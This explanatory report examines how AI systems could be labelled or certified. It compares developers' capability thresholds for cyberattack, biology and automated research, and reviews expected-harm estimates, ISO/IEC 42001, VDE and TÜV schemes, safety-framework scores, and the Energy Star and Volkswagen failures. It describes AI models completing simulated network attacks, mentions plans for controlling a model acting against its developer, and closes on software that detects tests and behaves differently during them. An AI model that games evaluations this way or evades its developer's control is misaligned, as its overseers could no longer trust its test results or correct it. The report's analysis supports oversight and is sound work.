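| OpenAI, version 2, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out novel attacks on such targets from a general goal | Ability |

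Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one for the automation of research. An earlier version named cyberattack as a possible serious risk but set no threshold for it, and version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still has a section on cyber levels. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its own framework, but the company still applied the definitions in the table when it assessed Astra in September.

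Two models released in April 2026 show the effect of these differences. Britain's AI Security Institute tested both on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, added safeguards and started a programme to give vetted users more access. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply to it. Anthropic can still restrict a model, but outsiders have no published cyber criterion against which to check its decision.

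A model could also cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Suppose it can automate attacks on reasonably well-protected companies, but criminals already succeed almost as often without it. It has the ability described in OpenAI's High level but adds little harm.

None of these definitions quantifies "many", "hardened" or "severe". In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, and by September it had concluded that Astra was. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While taking it, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had Astra successfully attack a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. OpenAI treated this evidence as enough, which was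 the cautious choice, but another assessor could reasonably object that a browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems.

Caution also makes the ratings hard to compare. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI would plan as though each new model could reach High. Its models' score in a hacking exercise had risen from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025. That policy makes sense when tests give only a lower bound on capability. But a High rating may mean either that OpenAI has shown the model has the ability or only that it could not rule this out, and a label would have to show which.

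The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards during development. Anthropic's early policies similarly committed it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It asks developers for a strong argument that their models are safe but does not specify which tests would settle the question, because Anthropic believes nobody can yet do so in detail. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, finds that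 Google DeepMind's framework also still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

### Measuring risk as expected harm

Anterola and colleagues want to translate this varied wording into a common unit. For cyberattacks and biological weapons they propose expected harm, the number of attempts (N) times the chance that each succeeds (P) times the harm of a success (h). They calculate it separately for each pathway, meaning a kind of attack by a kind of attacker, such as ransomware attacks on small firms by criminal gangs. The model is responsible only for the difference from the baseline, the harm that would happen without it:

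additional harm = (N × P × h with the model) − (N × P × h without it).

Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% of them succeed, and each success does $1 million of harm. The baseline is $20 million a year. With the model, they make 1,500 attempts and 3% succeed, so expected harm rises to $45 million, an additional $25 million. More attempts alone would have added $10 million, and so would a higher success rate alone. Together they add more than $20 million because the extra attempts also succeed more often.

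The last step is to multiply the additional harm by a factor for who can use the model. Public access through the developer's service has a factor of 1. Restricted access has a lower factor, and a model that anyone can download may have a higher one, since users can copy it and remove its safeguards. With a factor of 0.1, the model in the example adds $2.5 million of harm, and with a factor of 2 it adds $50 million. The factor applies only to the additional harm, not to the baseline. If it multiplied the full $45 million, a model that nobody could use would appear to prevent $20 million of harm.

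Now suppose that a regulator accepts up to $30 million of additional harm. The model passes, but a modest change to any one input reverses the verdict:

| Input changed | Original value | New value | Additional harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $25 million |
| Attempts with the model | 1,500 | 1,700 | $31 million |
| Success rate with the model | 3% | 3.5% | $32.5 million |
| Success rate without the model | 2% | 1.4% | $31 million |
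| Harm per success | $1 million | $1.3 million | $32.5 million |
| Access factor | 1 | 1.3 | $32.5 million |

Errors in the inputs to a harm estimate multiply. If the number of attempts with the model could be from 1,250 to 1,750, their success rate from 2.5% to 3.5%, and the harm per success from $0.5 million to $2 million, the additional harm could be from about $6 million to $83 million. Measuring a 3% success rate to within half a percentage point takes about 4,500 independent trials, but the two April models had ten trials each in the simulated network attack.

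### The cyber estimate

For real cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues take a baseline of $500 billion a year from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, whose 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide the total among ten pathways, from mass phishing to attacks on a whole country's systems, and choose each pathway's numbers so that the ten add up to that total. They then estimate how many extra attempts public access to a model like Mythos Preview would cause, and how many of those would succeed.

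For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, the baseline is 50,000 attempts a year. Half succeed, causing $4 million of harm each, or $100 billion in total. The model adds 10% more attempts, or 5,000, and 60% of these succeed, a rate taken from the 6 completions in 10 on the simulated network. The additional harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Across all ten pathways, the additional harm is $67.9 billion a year.

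This calculation counts only extra attempts, so it is narrower than the general formula. If the model also raised the success rate of the original 50,000 attempts from 50% to 60%, the additional harm on this pathway would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

The estimate then depends on who has access. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

| Who can use the model | Factor | Baseline of 100 | Baseline of 500 | Baseline of 1,000 |
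|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by download | 2 | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| The public, through the developer's service | 1 | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| The public, with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted customers | 0.001–0.09 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| The developer's staff | about 0 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

The paper compares these amounts with the damage threshold in SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because the law's threshold applies to a single incident, while the estimates add up a year of mostly small ones.

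Public access exceeds $1 billion by a wide margin at every baseline. At the central baseline, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows to get below $1 billion. Access for vetted customers appears to do so, but its factors are the researchers' own unsourced assumptions. If the true factors were a little over three times as high, vetted access would also exceed $1 billion. Determining whether it does would require measuring how often impostors pass identity checks, how often users evade monitoring, and how well the developer protects the model from theft.

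A more basic problem is that the estimate does not justify setting a capability threshold at Mythos Preview's level of skill. About $50 billion of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, common malware and other attacks by less skilled criminals. On the same assumptions, a much weaker model that never completed the simulated network attack would still add $49.9 billion, which is also far above $1 billion.

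Two parts of the model also give different chances of success for that skill. Multiplying the estimated chances at each stage of a network takeover gives 8.4%, while the simulated network gives 60%. Anterola and colleagues use the higher figure and do not resolve the difference. Using 8.4% would lower the total only to about $52 billion, again because the less skilled attacks account for most of it.

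Finally, the estimate leaves out the model's benefits to defenders. As a check, the paper considers what happens if better defence cancels some of the additional harm from less skilled attacks. Cancelling three quarters of that harm reduces the estimate to $30.7 billion, and cancelling all of it reduces the estimate to about $18 billion. But defenders could also use the model against attacks that would have happened anyway. If public access helped them prevent 14% of the existing $500 billion in harm, they would save $70 billion, more than the whole estimated harm from the model. Nobody has shown whether they would save that much. Until someone estimates the benefits as well, the $67.9 billion figure cannot show whether releasing such a model does more harm than good.

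### A trigger without a dollar figure

Anterola and colleagues base their proposed cyber threshold on a series of levels, not on the dollar estimate. At the lowest level, a developer would have to strengthen its safeguards if its model ever completed the whole simulated network attack using no more than 100 million tokens and a fixed software set-up. No model from before 2026 had done so. A first success is a real change in ability, and a regulator would not have to justify a particular success rate as the limit, such as 5% rather than 6%. An independent laboratory could also repeat the test.

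A single lucky completion can trigger the proposal's rule, which is meant to prevent this. The rule requires the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, and any completion at all puts it there. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. Requiring two completions, or a lower end above 1%, would give some protection against luck.

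Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error. A model that can complete the attack 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten trials. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, although the paper lists models that failed all ten at under 5%. To rule out rates above 5%, a regulator would need about 60 trials without a success.

Limiting the number of tokens a model can use in a test makes results comparable, but attackers do not have to observe the limit. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails the test may therefore succeed for an attacker who uses more tokens. The limit should reflect how many tokens a serious attacker could afford, and a label would have to state it.

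Higher levels would cover finding flaws independently and carrying out complete attacks on well-protected targets. Anterola and colleagues keep these skills separate because they do not advance together. One outside analysis put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in turning flaws into working attacks, but its lead in finding flaws was less clear. A single cyber grade would hide this difference.

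### Why biology gets no number

The companies agree more closely on biological weapons than on cyberattack, at least at their lower levels. Each is concerned about models that give substantial help to people with limited expertise or resources. But Anterola and colleagues conclude that no one can yet express this concern as a defensible number.

Estimates of the risk from biological attacks would measure harm in casualties instead of dollars, but there is no record from which to estimate any of the three inputs. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed the success rate, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can estimate the chance of each step in an attack, but they have no data to check those estimates against, whereas researchers can use breach reports and insurance claims to correct cybercrime estimates that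 are badly wrong.

Knowledge is also only part of what an attacker needs. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, and some stages depend on materials or practical skill. Suppose there are three stages with chances of 50%, 10% and 1%, giving 0.05% overall. A model that makes the first stage certain only doubles this to 0.1%. Doubling the chance at the last stage would have the same effect, but that chance could then rise another tenfold. An attacker may also have several routes through a stage, which makes the chance of passing it higher than for any single route. The practical barriers may not last, because automated laboratories and specialised design software may be weakening them.

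Existing tests do not fill the gap. On a test of practical virology knowledge, leading models score about 52% and experts about 22%, but a written test leaves out most of the practical work. Anthropic's trials come closer by comparing the plans people write with and without a model's help. Claude Opus 4 improved people's scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small and had no published confidence intervals, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is probably not meaningful.

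Anterola and colleagues found no test of models' biological capabilities that covers a whole attack, still distinguishes between the best models and has been independently confirmed. They therefore only outline a future threshold, which would apply when expert estimates showed, with stated confidence, that a model substantially raised the chance of success at the hardest stages of an attack. Nobody has produced those estimates in a form that developers share.

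Anthropic has reworded its upper threshold. The earlier version covered models that could "significantly help" well-supported teams develop weapons far more destructive than any in the past. In April 2026 Anthropic conceded that many models already met this wording, read literally. Since May the threshold has instead covered models that could replace the few world-leading specialists such a project would otherwise need. This is closer to what Anthropic fears, but the policy still does not name a test for deciding whether a model meets the threshold.

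### A break in the trend of AI research

The third area is automated AI research. A model that speeds up the development of its successors would leave less time to prepare for every other risk, even though it does not harm anyone directly. Anterola and colleagues look for a sudden rise in the rate of progress here, rather than trying to estimate expected harm.

All three companies already use this idea. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates. OpenAI's is met if a full generation's worth of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months. Anthropic's is met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubled, probably because of automation.

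The paper shows that the two numerical rules can be equivalent. Doubling the rate of progress for a year produces 24 months' progress, and five times the usual rate for three months produces 15 months' progress. Both are 12 months more than usual. Anterola and colleagues choose the second rule as a minimum for the whole industry because it requires a more extreme acceleration to trigger.

To apply the rule, they compare a company's new model with an earlier one released at least three months before. Progress is the rise in capability score (C) divided by the time between the releases (t):

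r = (C new − C old) ÷ (t new − t old).

The model crosses the threshold if r is at least five times r₀, the company's rate in a fixed earlier period. The scores come from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale and can add harder tests as models improve.

On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 161 and Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, a gain of 43.6 points a year. The paper calculates the earlier rate from Claude 3 Opus, which scored 122, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 138 and came out 357 days later. That rate is 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the newer rate to the earlier one is 2.66, so Mythos Preview does not cross the threshold. It would have needed a score of about 175.

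This conclusion is much firmer than the cyber estimate. Anterola and colleagues read the scores from a graph, but even if each score were wrong by one point in the least favourable direction, the ratio would be 3.4, still below five. Comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, released 61 days earlier, gives a ratio of 3.29.

Yet a ratio of 2.66 exceeds the doubling in Anthropic's own rule. If that pace lasted for a year, Anthropic would have to decide whether the likely cause was automation or more staff or computing power. It would also have to compare the pace with the fastest earlier progress it had sustained without much help from AI. The common rule doesn't require identifying the cause, and Anterola and colleagues argue that faster progress may call for more safeguards whatever its source.

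The rule can miss large accelerations. A company that progressed at four times its old rate for a year would gain 36 months of extra progress, three times as much as the rule is meant to catch, without crossing the threshold. Delaying a release also lowers the ratio. If a model just reached a ratio of five after 134 days and the company held it back for another 30, the ratio would fall to about 4.1. A regulator could prevent this by using the date when the company's own staff first had the model, but would need access to the company's internal records.

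The trend-break rule also gives a late warning. Mythos Preview's gains came from work done before it existed, and its own contribution to research would show up only in later models. Because the rule describes a series of models rather than the one on sale, it is more useful to a regulator tracking a company than to a buyer choosing a product.

### Common thresholds and false precision

Competition between developers is one reason to set common thresholds. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. A shared minimum would put cautious developers at less of a disadvantage, because rivals would have to act at the same point. Companies could still set stricter thresholds. Anthropic also suggests that outside bodies should ultimately judge developers' safety arguments, and OpenAI has called for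 harmonised rules on transparency and accountability.

Current law gives developers a reason to keep their thresholds vague. SB 53 can penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework but not for missing a standard shared by the industry. A company that publishes a precise, demanding threshold therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises to use its judgement. A common threshold would remove the advantage of being vague.

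People can also disagree more productively about numbers than about a term like "severe scale", because they can replace an estimate they dispute and recalculate. For example, someone might think that Mythos Preview would lead to 2% more attacks on large companies, not 10%.

Readers may remember a precise figure but forget the assumptions behind it. A figure of $67.9 billion looks like a measurement, although it comes from a baseline with a tenfold range of uncertainty and pathway figures chosen to match it. In biology, a result of 1.97 against a limit of 2 could decide how heavily a company guards a model, even though the trial is not precise enough to distinguish the two values. Precise tests also go out of date. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench, a once-standard cyber test, as an indicator because leading models now score about 93% on it.

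These objections are strong against a common limit in dollars or casualties, but weaker against a trigger based on a task that a model either completes or doesn't. Regulators could adopt such a trigger for cyberattack now, with more trials and a larger token budget. They could then require every developer whose model meets it to show that its safeguards work. The expected-harm calculation would help regulators decide which safeguards to examine first. For biology, they would have to rely on expert judgement and publish the reasons for it.

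A label based on such a trigger could state only that testers did not see a particular version of a model complete a particular task in 60 attempts at a stated budget. It could not call the model safe, and it would lapse if someone found a better way to use the same model. If a model did complete the task, a buyer would need to know how well the developer controls access and responds to misuse, which no test of the model alone can show.

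## Certifying a developer's practices

To judge how well a developer controls access to its models and responds to misuse, an assessor has to examine the developer's written procedures, its records, and who has the authority to stop a release. Food inspectors similarly check a kitchen's cleaning records instead of tasting every meal.

Certifying practices avoids some of the difficulties of measuring models. A company's procedures usually change more slowly than its products, and an assessor can read them before anything has gone wrong. The drawback, as with environmental management schemes such as EMAS, is that good procedures do not guarantee a good product.

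### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

The main international standard for certifying a developer's practices is ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system*, published in December 2023. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation runs its work. The standard follows the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle, in which the organisation sets aims and procedures, carries them out, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. Both companies that develop AI and those that only use it can be certified.

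The standard requires an organisation to keep improving its management system. Suppose an internal review at a bank finds that staff launched a credit-scoring model without the required approval. The bank could show an auditor the review, the minutes of a decision to block unapproved launches, and a later check that found an approval for every launch since. These records would be good evidence of improvement, but the auditor could not tell from them whether the model scores applicants fairly.

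Holders describe the certificate in similarly general terms. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says certification means that an independent third party has confirmed that the company is "taking proactive steps to manage risks and opportunities" from AI. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Information Technology Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*, a guide from the certification company SAI Assurance, says the standard covers governance across an organisation rather than the details of specific AI applications.

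Two companies certified for their practices can sell very different products. For example, one maker of hiring software might correct it whenever the pass rates of men and women differ by more than 2 percentage points, while another acts only when the gap reaches 10 points. Both have a policy, measure the gap and correct breaches, so both could hold the certificate. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) observes that early drafts of such standards either deliberately left the meaning of "responsible" AI open or defined it in detail that might not match what society wants. It argues that governments should set the aims. Leaving the aims open lets one standard serve both a bank and a hospital, but buyers then can't use the certificate to compare products.

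Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald point out in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) that the certificate does not show that a company complies with the EU's AI Act either. European standards bodies are writing a separate quality-management standard for the Act, and DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) is the German edition of a draft of it.

### Grading a system by its documents

Other schemes apply to a single AI system but still rely heavily on how its developer works. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, published one in 2022. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) sets out how to grade a product from A to G on transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. The scale deliberately resembles the EU's energy label, according to *AI Trust Standard & Label*, an entry in the OECD's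 catalogue of AI tools.

VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables, which form a tree. A value such as transparency is too abstract to check directly, so the specification divides it into four criteria, one of which is the documentation of data sets. Each criterion has several indicators, which are questions about the product. Each indicator has a set of observables, which are the possible answers, and each answer carries a grade. The first indicator under data sets asks whether the developer has documented the data's origin:

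| Grade | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|
| A | Structured datasheets with details of how the data were collected, who collected them and how they were handled |
| B | Structured datasheets with some of these details missing |
| C | Incomplete details, without structured datasheets |
| D | Only general information about the data's origin |
| G | No documentation |

The maker of a skin-cancer detector could earn an A with a datasheet listing the hospitals that supplied the images, the people who collected them and the steps used to clean them, even if nearly all the images showed pale skin. A second indicator, whether the developer has analysed the data's characteristics, is meant to detect that problem.

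Averaging the grades can hide a failure on the second indicator. The assessor converts each grade to a number, from 0 for A to 6 for G, then averages the indicators under each criterion and rounds to the nearest whole number. The assessor then does the same with the criteria under each value. If the detector's maker gets an A for documenting the data's origin and a G for never analysing the data, the criterion averages 3, which is a D. If the other three transparency criteria all get an A, transparency averages 0.75, which rounds to a B.

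The specification can partly remedy this by making an indicator a necessary condition, so that a G on that indicator gives the whole criterion a G. It does not do this for the analysis of data sets. Even if it did, the transparency rating would fall only to a C, because the specification has no equivalent rule for combining criteria into a value.

VDE's specification also sets no minimum grade, leaving that to buyers and governments. A later German standard adds one. VDE, the Fraunhofer research institute IAIS and others developed it for systems below the AI Act's high-risk category, and VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) suggests that small companies use it when bidding for contracts. Under the procedure described in OECD's *MISSION KI*, a company first works out how much protection its application needs on each point. Non-discrimination, for example, matters little for software that distributes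 electricity. The company then grades the system from A to D, and it must get an A wherever the need for protection is high. The result is a pass or a fail, and it applies only to the version assessed. Outside validation is optional, so the company can do all of this itself, and it has an incentive to find that its needs are low.

Neither scheme has much visible uptake. The OECD catalogue lists no use cases for either, although that may only mean nobody has submitted one. VDE's work contributes to international standards. IEEE Standards Association (2024) announced a joint specification that combines VDE's work with two other frameworks.

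### Commercial marks

Testing companies sell their own marks. The German company TÜV SÜD has one for low-risk AI, and its first uses include software that controls automatic sliding doors to save energy. TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) offers an audit catalogue for AI in safety-critical uses. A buyer can judge such a mark only if the company publishes its criteria, as TÜV Saarland (2025) does for its *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* ("tested AI application") mark.

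TÜV Saarland requires, among other things, that the system's operation be monitored and documented. The monitoring must cover relevant aspects of performance, and structured logs of relevant events must be kept for an appropriate time. An insurer with a customer-service chatbot could offer monthly figures on wrong answers, dated logs of faults and updates, and a written rule on how long it keeps the logs.

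The words "relevant" and "appropriate" leave a lot to the assessor's judgment. One assessor might accept logs kept for three months, while another might insist on two years. The requirement also sets no limit on wrong answers, so a chatbot that is often wrong could satisfy it if the insurer keeps a good record of the errors. Publishing the criteria at least lets a buyer see this and ask for the figures.

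### Trying the catalogues on real systems

Autischer and colleagues tested how much such a catalogue reveals. They used one from Fraunhofer, a long questionnaire covering six dimensions of trustworthiness, to assess software that recognises emotions in faces. The software came from an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. Its developers no longer maintained it, so the researchers rebuilt it to be able to fix any faults they found. They assessed only reliability and fairness, two of the six dimensions, and they were assessing their own work.

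The documentation reported that the rebuilt model chose the right emotion out of four about 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, and this looked tolerable. Technical testing then showed a problem that an assessor who read only the documents would have missed. The model's average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, so it barely favoured one emotion over the others. A second measure, entropy, confirmed this. It was 1.38, just below the maximum of 1.39, which occurs when a model rates all four options equally likely.

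The researchers could not assess fairness at first because the training images had no labels for people's age, sex or race. They added these labels, collected more images and built a larger model. Its accuracy rose to 68%, above a minimum of 60%, and its confidence rose to 79%. They concluded that the model satisfied the catalogue on both dimensions.

That conclusion is open to question. The model's accuracy for people aged 70 or over was only 46%, at least 22 points lower than for any other age group. The researchers accepted this because they could not find more images of older people, who are not the installation's main audience, and they note that other uses would require a fix. They also count the model's higher confidence as an improvement, but if 79% is its average confidence over all its answers, it has gone from too little confidence to too much, because it is right only 68% of the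 time. The catalogue clearly helped its users find and fix faults, but the pass depended on their judgement of what was good enough.

A Swiss project has built a larger scheme with the certification company CertX. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues drew on 38 laws, standards and guides to write 139 objectives and 260 ways of showing that a system meets them. To meet the objective on defining measures of performance, the applicant chooses suitable measures, states the results it expects on its training and test data, and justifies the choice. As with ISO/IEC 42001, the applicant sets its own target.

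The project also reviewed 95 technical methods for testing models. It tried its tools on two image-recognition systems, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites. Forster and colleagues call the trials a success but report no scores, so readers cannot tell whether either system would have passed. They acknowledge that human oversight has 62 objectives but few established measures, and that fairness is not yet in the scheme and has no universally accepted measure. They also say large language models will need new requirements because their behaviour depends so much on context.

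### Twelve safety frameworks, 65 criteria

Developers publish their capability thresholds in documents called safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), most of them researchers at SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks in December 2025. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (with safeguards, for example) and governing the whole process.

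A framework scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, depending on how fully it covers that criterion. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a loose one ("we may consider"). One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and another scored governance, then two more checked all 780 scores for consistency. The paper includes the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so outsiders can challenge it.

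Total scores range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, so low scores are expected, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. If a label followed the EU Ecolabel's rule of thumb and went to the best 10–20% of the market, one or two of the twelve companies would receive it, each with about a third of the marks.

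The largest gaps are in basic parts of risk management. Almost no company commits to looking for kinds of risk it has not already listed. Every company scores below 25% on stating how much risk it will accept, because terms such as "severe" have no measurable meaning. Plans for keeping control of a model that acts against its developer's wishes mostly describe future research. Independent oversight is also rare. Only Anthropic describes an executive responsible for risk in any detail, and seven companies do not mention internal audit at all.

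Several companies also judge their risk relative to their competitors', so standards could fall across the whole industry without any company appearing to get worse.

The assessment scores companies' published promises rather than their conduct, so a company with good unpublished practices scores badly and one that breaks its promises loses no points. xAI, for instance, committed to sharing its test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. The scores also go out of date quickly. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version of its framework assessed here. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

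### How weights and partial credit shape a total

The four groups of criteria count equally towards the total. This choice decides who comes first:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% |
| Analysing risks | 21% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% |
| **Total, equal weights** | **34.3%** | 33.3% |
| **Total, first two groups counted twice** | 30.7% | **32.2%** |

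Someone could reasonably give the first two groups double weight, because a company cannot guard against a risk it has not identified or measured. Anthropic's total is then (2 × 26 + 2 × 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 6, or 30.7%, and OpenAI moves ahead with 32.2%. Meta also overtakes G42. OpenAI passes Anthropic once the first two groups count about 1.3 times as much as the others. Neither set of weights is wrong, so a label should not depend on a lead of one point.

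Small differences in judgement matter too. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising one score from 25% ("partially addressed") to 50% ("moderately addressed") would add about 0.4 points to a company's total, so three such changes would erase Anthropic's lead.

Partial credit also lets companies with very different practices reach the same total. For example, a certificate might score companies on their commitments to pause development when safeguards are missing and to undergo outside audits. A company with an exemplary pause policy and no audit commitment scores 100% and 0%, while one with a half-developed version of each scores 50% on both. Their averages are equal, but only the first company has a commitment that anyone could rely on. Without partial credit, the first would meet one criterion and the second would meet neither. Partial credit can show a company where to improve, but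 a certificate also needs minimum scores on the most important criteria.

The choice of criteria can matter even more than the weights. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Another assessor, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind the same 20% but Meta only 5%, because it also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, such as safety research.

### Process or outcomes

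All these schemes mainly assess process. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue that certification should instead be based on verified outcomes, meaning a system's effects on people once it is in use. They too compare AI with cars, which need independent tests and accident records as well as good factory procedures. For a medical system, an outcome would be whether patients received the right treatment sooner. A model's score on a safety test is not an outcome, because it describes behaviour in a controlled setting.

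The argument applies Akerlof's market for lemons to safety, a quality that buyers cannot see. Process certificates do not solve this problem because they show effort rather than results. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reviewed ten existing instruments, including ISO/IEC 42001, and found that none requires evidence that a system benefits anyone. They rated ISO/IEC 42001 strong on assurance and coverage of a system's whole life, but gave it the lowest rating for measuring impact and giving the market a usable signal.

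The model proposed for a better scheme is LEED, the most widely used rating system for green buildings. A building earns points for energy, water, materials, indoor environment and site, and can reach one of four levels without a perfect score in any category. In the AI version, a system that did well on safety and transparency but had no long-term evidence of benefit would get an entry-level certificate. Its developer could reach higher levels by collecting stronger evidence.

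The comparison is a good argument for having several levels, because developers could join early and would have a reason to improve. But high scores in one area can make up for low scores in another, which is easier to justify for a building's water use than for a medical chatbot's dangerous advice. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that a scheme needs a minimum standard on risk as well as levels.

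LEED is also a weaker example of certifying outcomes than it seems. A new building can earn its rating from its design and predicted energy use, before its actual use has been measured for a year. The proposed AI scheme would start in much the same way. Its lowest level would use evidence that developers already produce, such as test results, monitoring logs and governance documents, and much of this is evidence of process rather than outcomes.

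The main reply to the argument for judging outcomes is that an assessor can check a developer's process before harm occurs. Stelling and colleagues point out that aviation and other industries learned from their accidents, but some harms from AI could be too large or irreversible for that. They think the purpose of a safety framework is to set out a company's practices early enough for others to examine them.

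Catastrophes are too rare for a clean record to distinguish a careful developer from a careless one. Suppose a careless developer has a 2% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe, and a careful one has a 0.2% chance. After five years, the careless developer has a 90% chance of a clean record and the careful one has a 99% chance. A certificate based on outcomes would probably go to both, despite a tenfold difference in risk. An inspector could tell them apart immediately if only one had tested its safeguards or given anyone the power to stop a release.

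The case for certifying a developer's practices depends on good procedures reducing harm, which Stelling and colleagues assume but do not show. Auditors must also check that the company follows its procedures, since a framework only states what the company promises to do. Even so, certifying process is the only practical option for catastrophic risks.

Most AI systems pose more ordinary risks, and for these the case for testing outcomes is much stronger. A hiring tool that screens 50,000 applicants a year produces enough decisions for an assessor to compare its treatment of different groups within weeks. A developer that offers only a certificate of its procedures for such a tool is avoiding a test it could take. In the emotion-recognition trial, even a perfect datasheet would not have shown that the software was wrong about most people over 70.

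## Checking that the criteria are met

Someone has to check the evidence behind a label, whether it covers a product's test results or a company's procedures. Two failures, one involving American appliances and the other German diesel cars, led to controls that labels for AI also need.

### Fake appliances and real cars

In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, invented four manufacturers and applied for Energy Star labels for 20 products that did not exist. *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that the programme approved 15 of them, rejected two, and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended. One approved product was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. The programme approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. When an official queried a dehumidifier that was supposedly 20% more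 efficient than any on the official list, the programme accepted an e-mail from the fake company as confirmation. Real companies tried to buy from two of the fake manufacturers because Energy Star listed them as partners.

For 16 of the products, Energy Star relied on the manufacturer's own figures. It approved 14 of these and rejected none. The other four needed independent verification, which worked only when officials followed it up. They rejected a ventilating fan after learning that the designated testing institute had never tested it, and a light bulb that had no results from an accredited laboratory. But they approved an air cleaner after the company simply stated by e-mail that the product met a safety standard. Energy Star gave no answer on the fourth product.

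The evidence should therefore come from someone other than the seller, and the label body should confirm it with the tester directly. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ended automatic approval in April 2010. From 2011 it required tests in recognised laboratories and certification by independent bodies, which must also retest a sample of products already on sale. A manufacturer's own laboratory can still run the test if a certification body supervises it. GAO's results show how easily a fraudulent company could get the label. GAO did not examine the existing checks on products in shops, so its results do not measure how many genuine products fell short of the label's criteria.

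Volkswagen sold about 482,000 diesel cars in the United States that passed the official laboratory test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. In September 2015 the EPA announced that software in the cars recognised the test, from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and ran the full emission controls only then. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. A BMW in the same study mostly stayed within the limit, so the road test was not simply too harsh.

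Volkswagen's software detected the official emissions test and reduced emissions during it, so an independent laboratory would not have caught the company by repeating that test. Products should therefore be tested in ordinary use, under conditions the manufacturer cannot predict. The European Union began requiring on-road emissions tests for new car models in September 2017.

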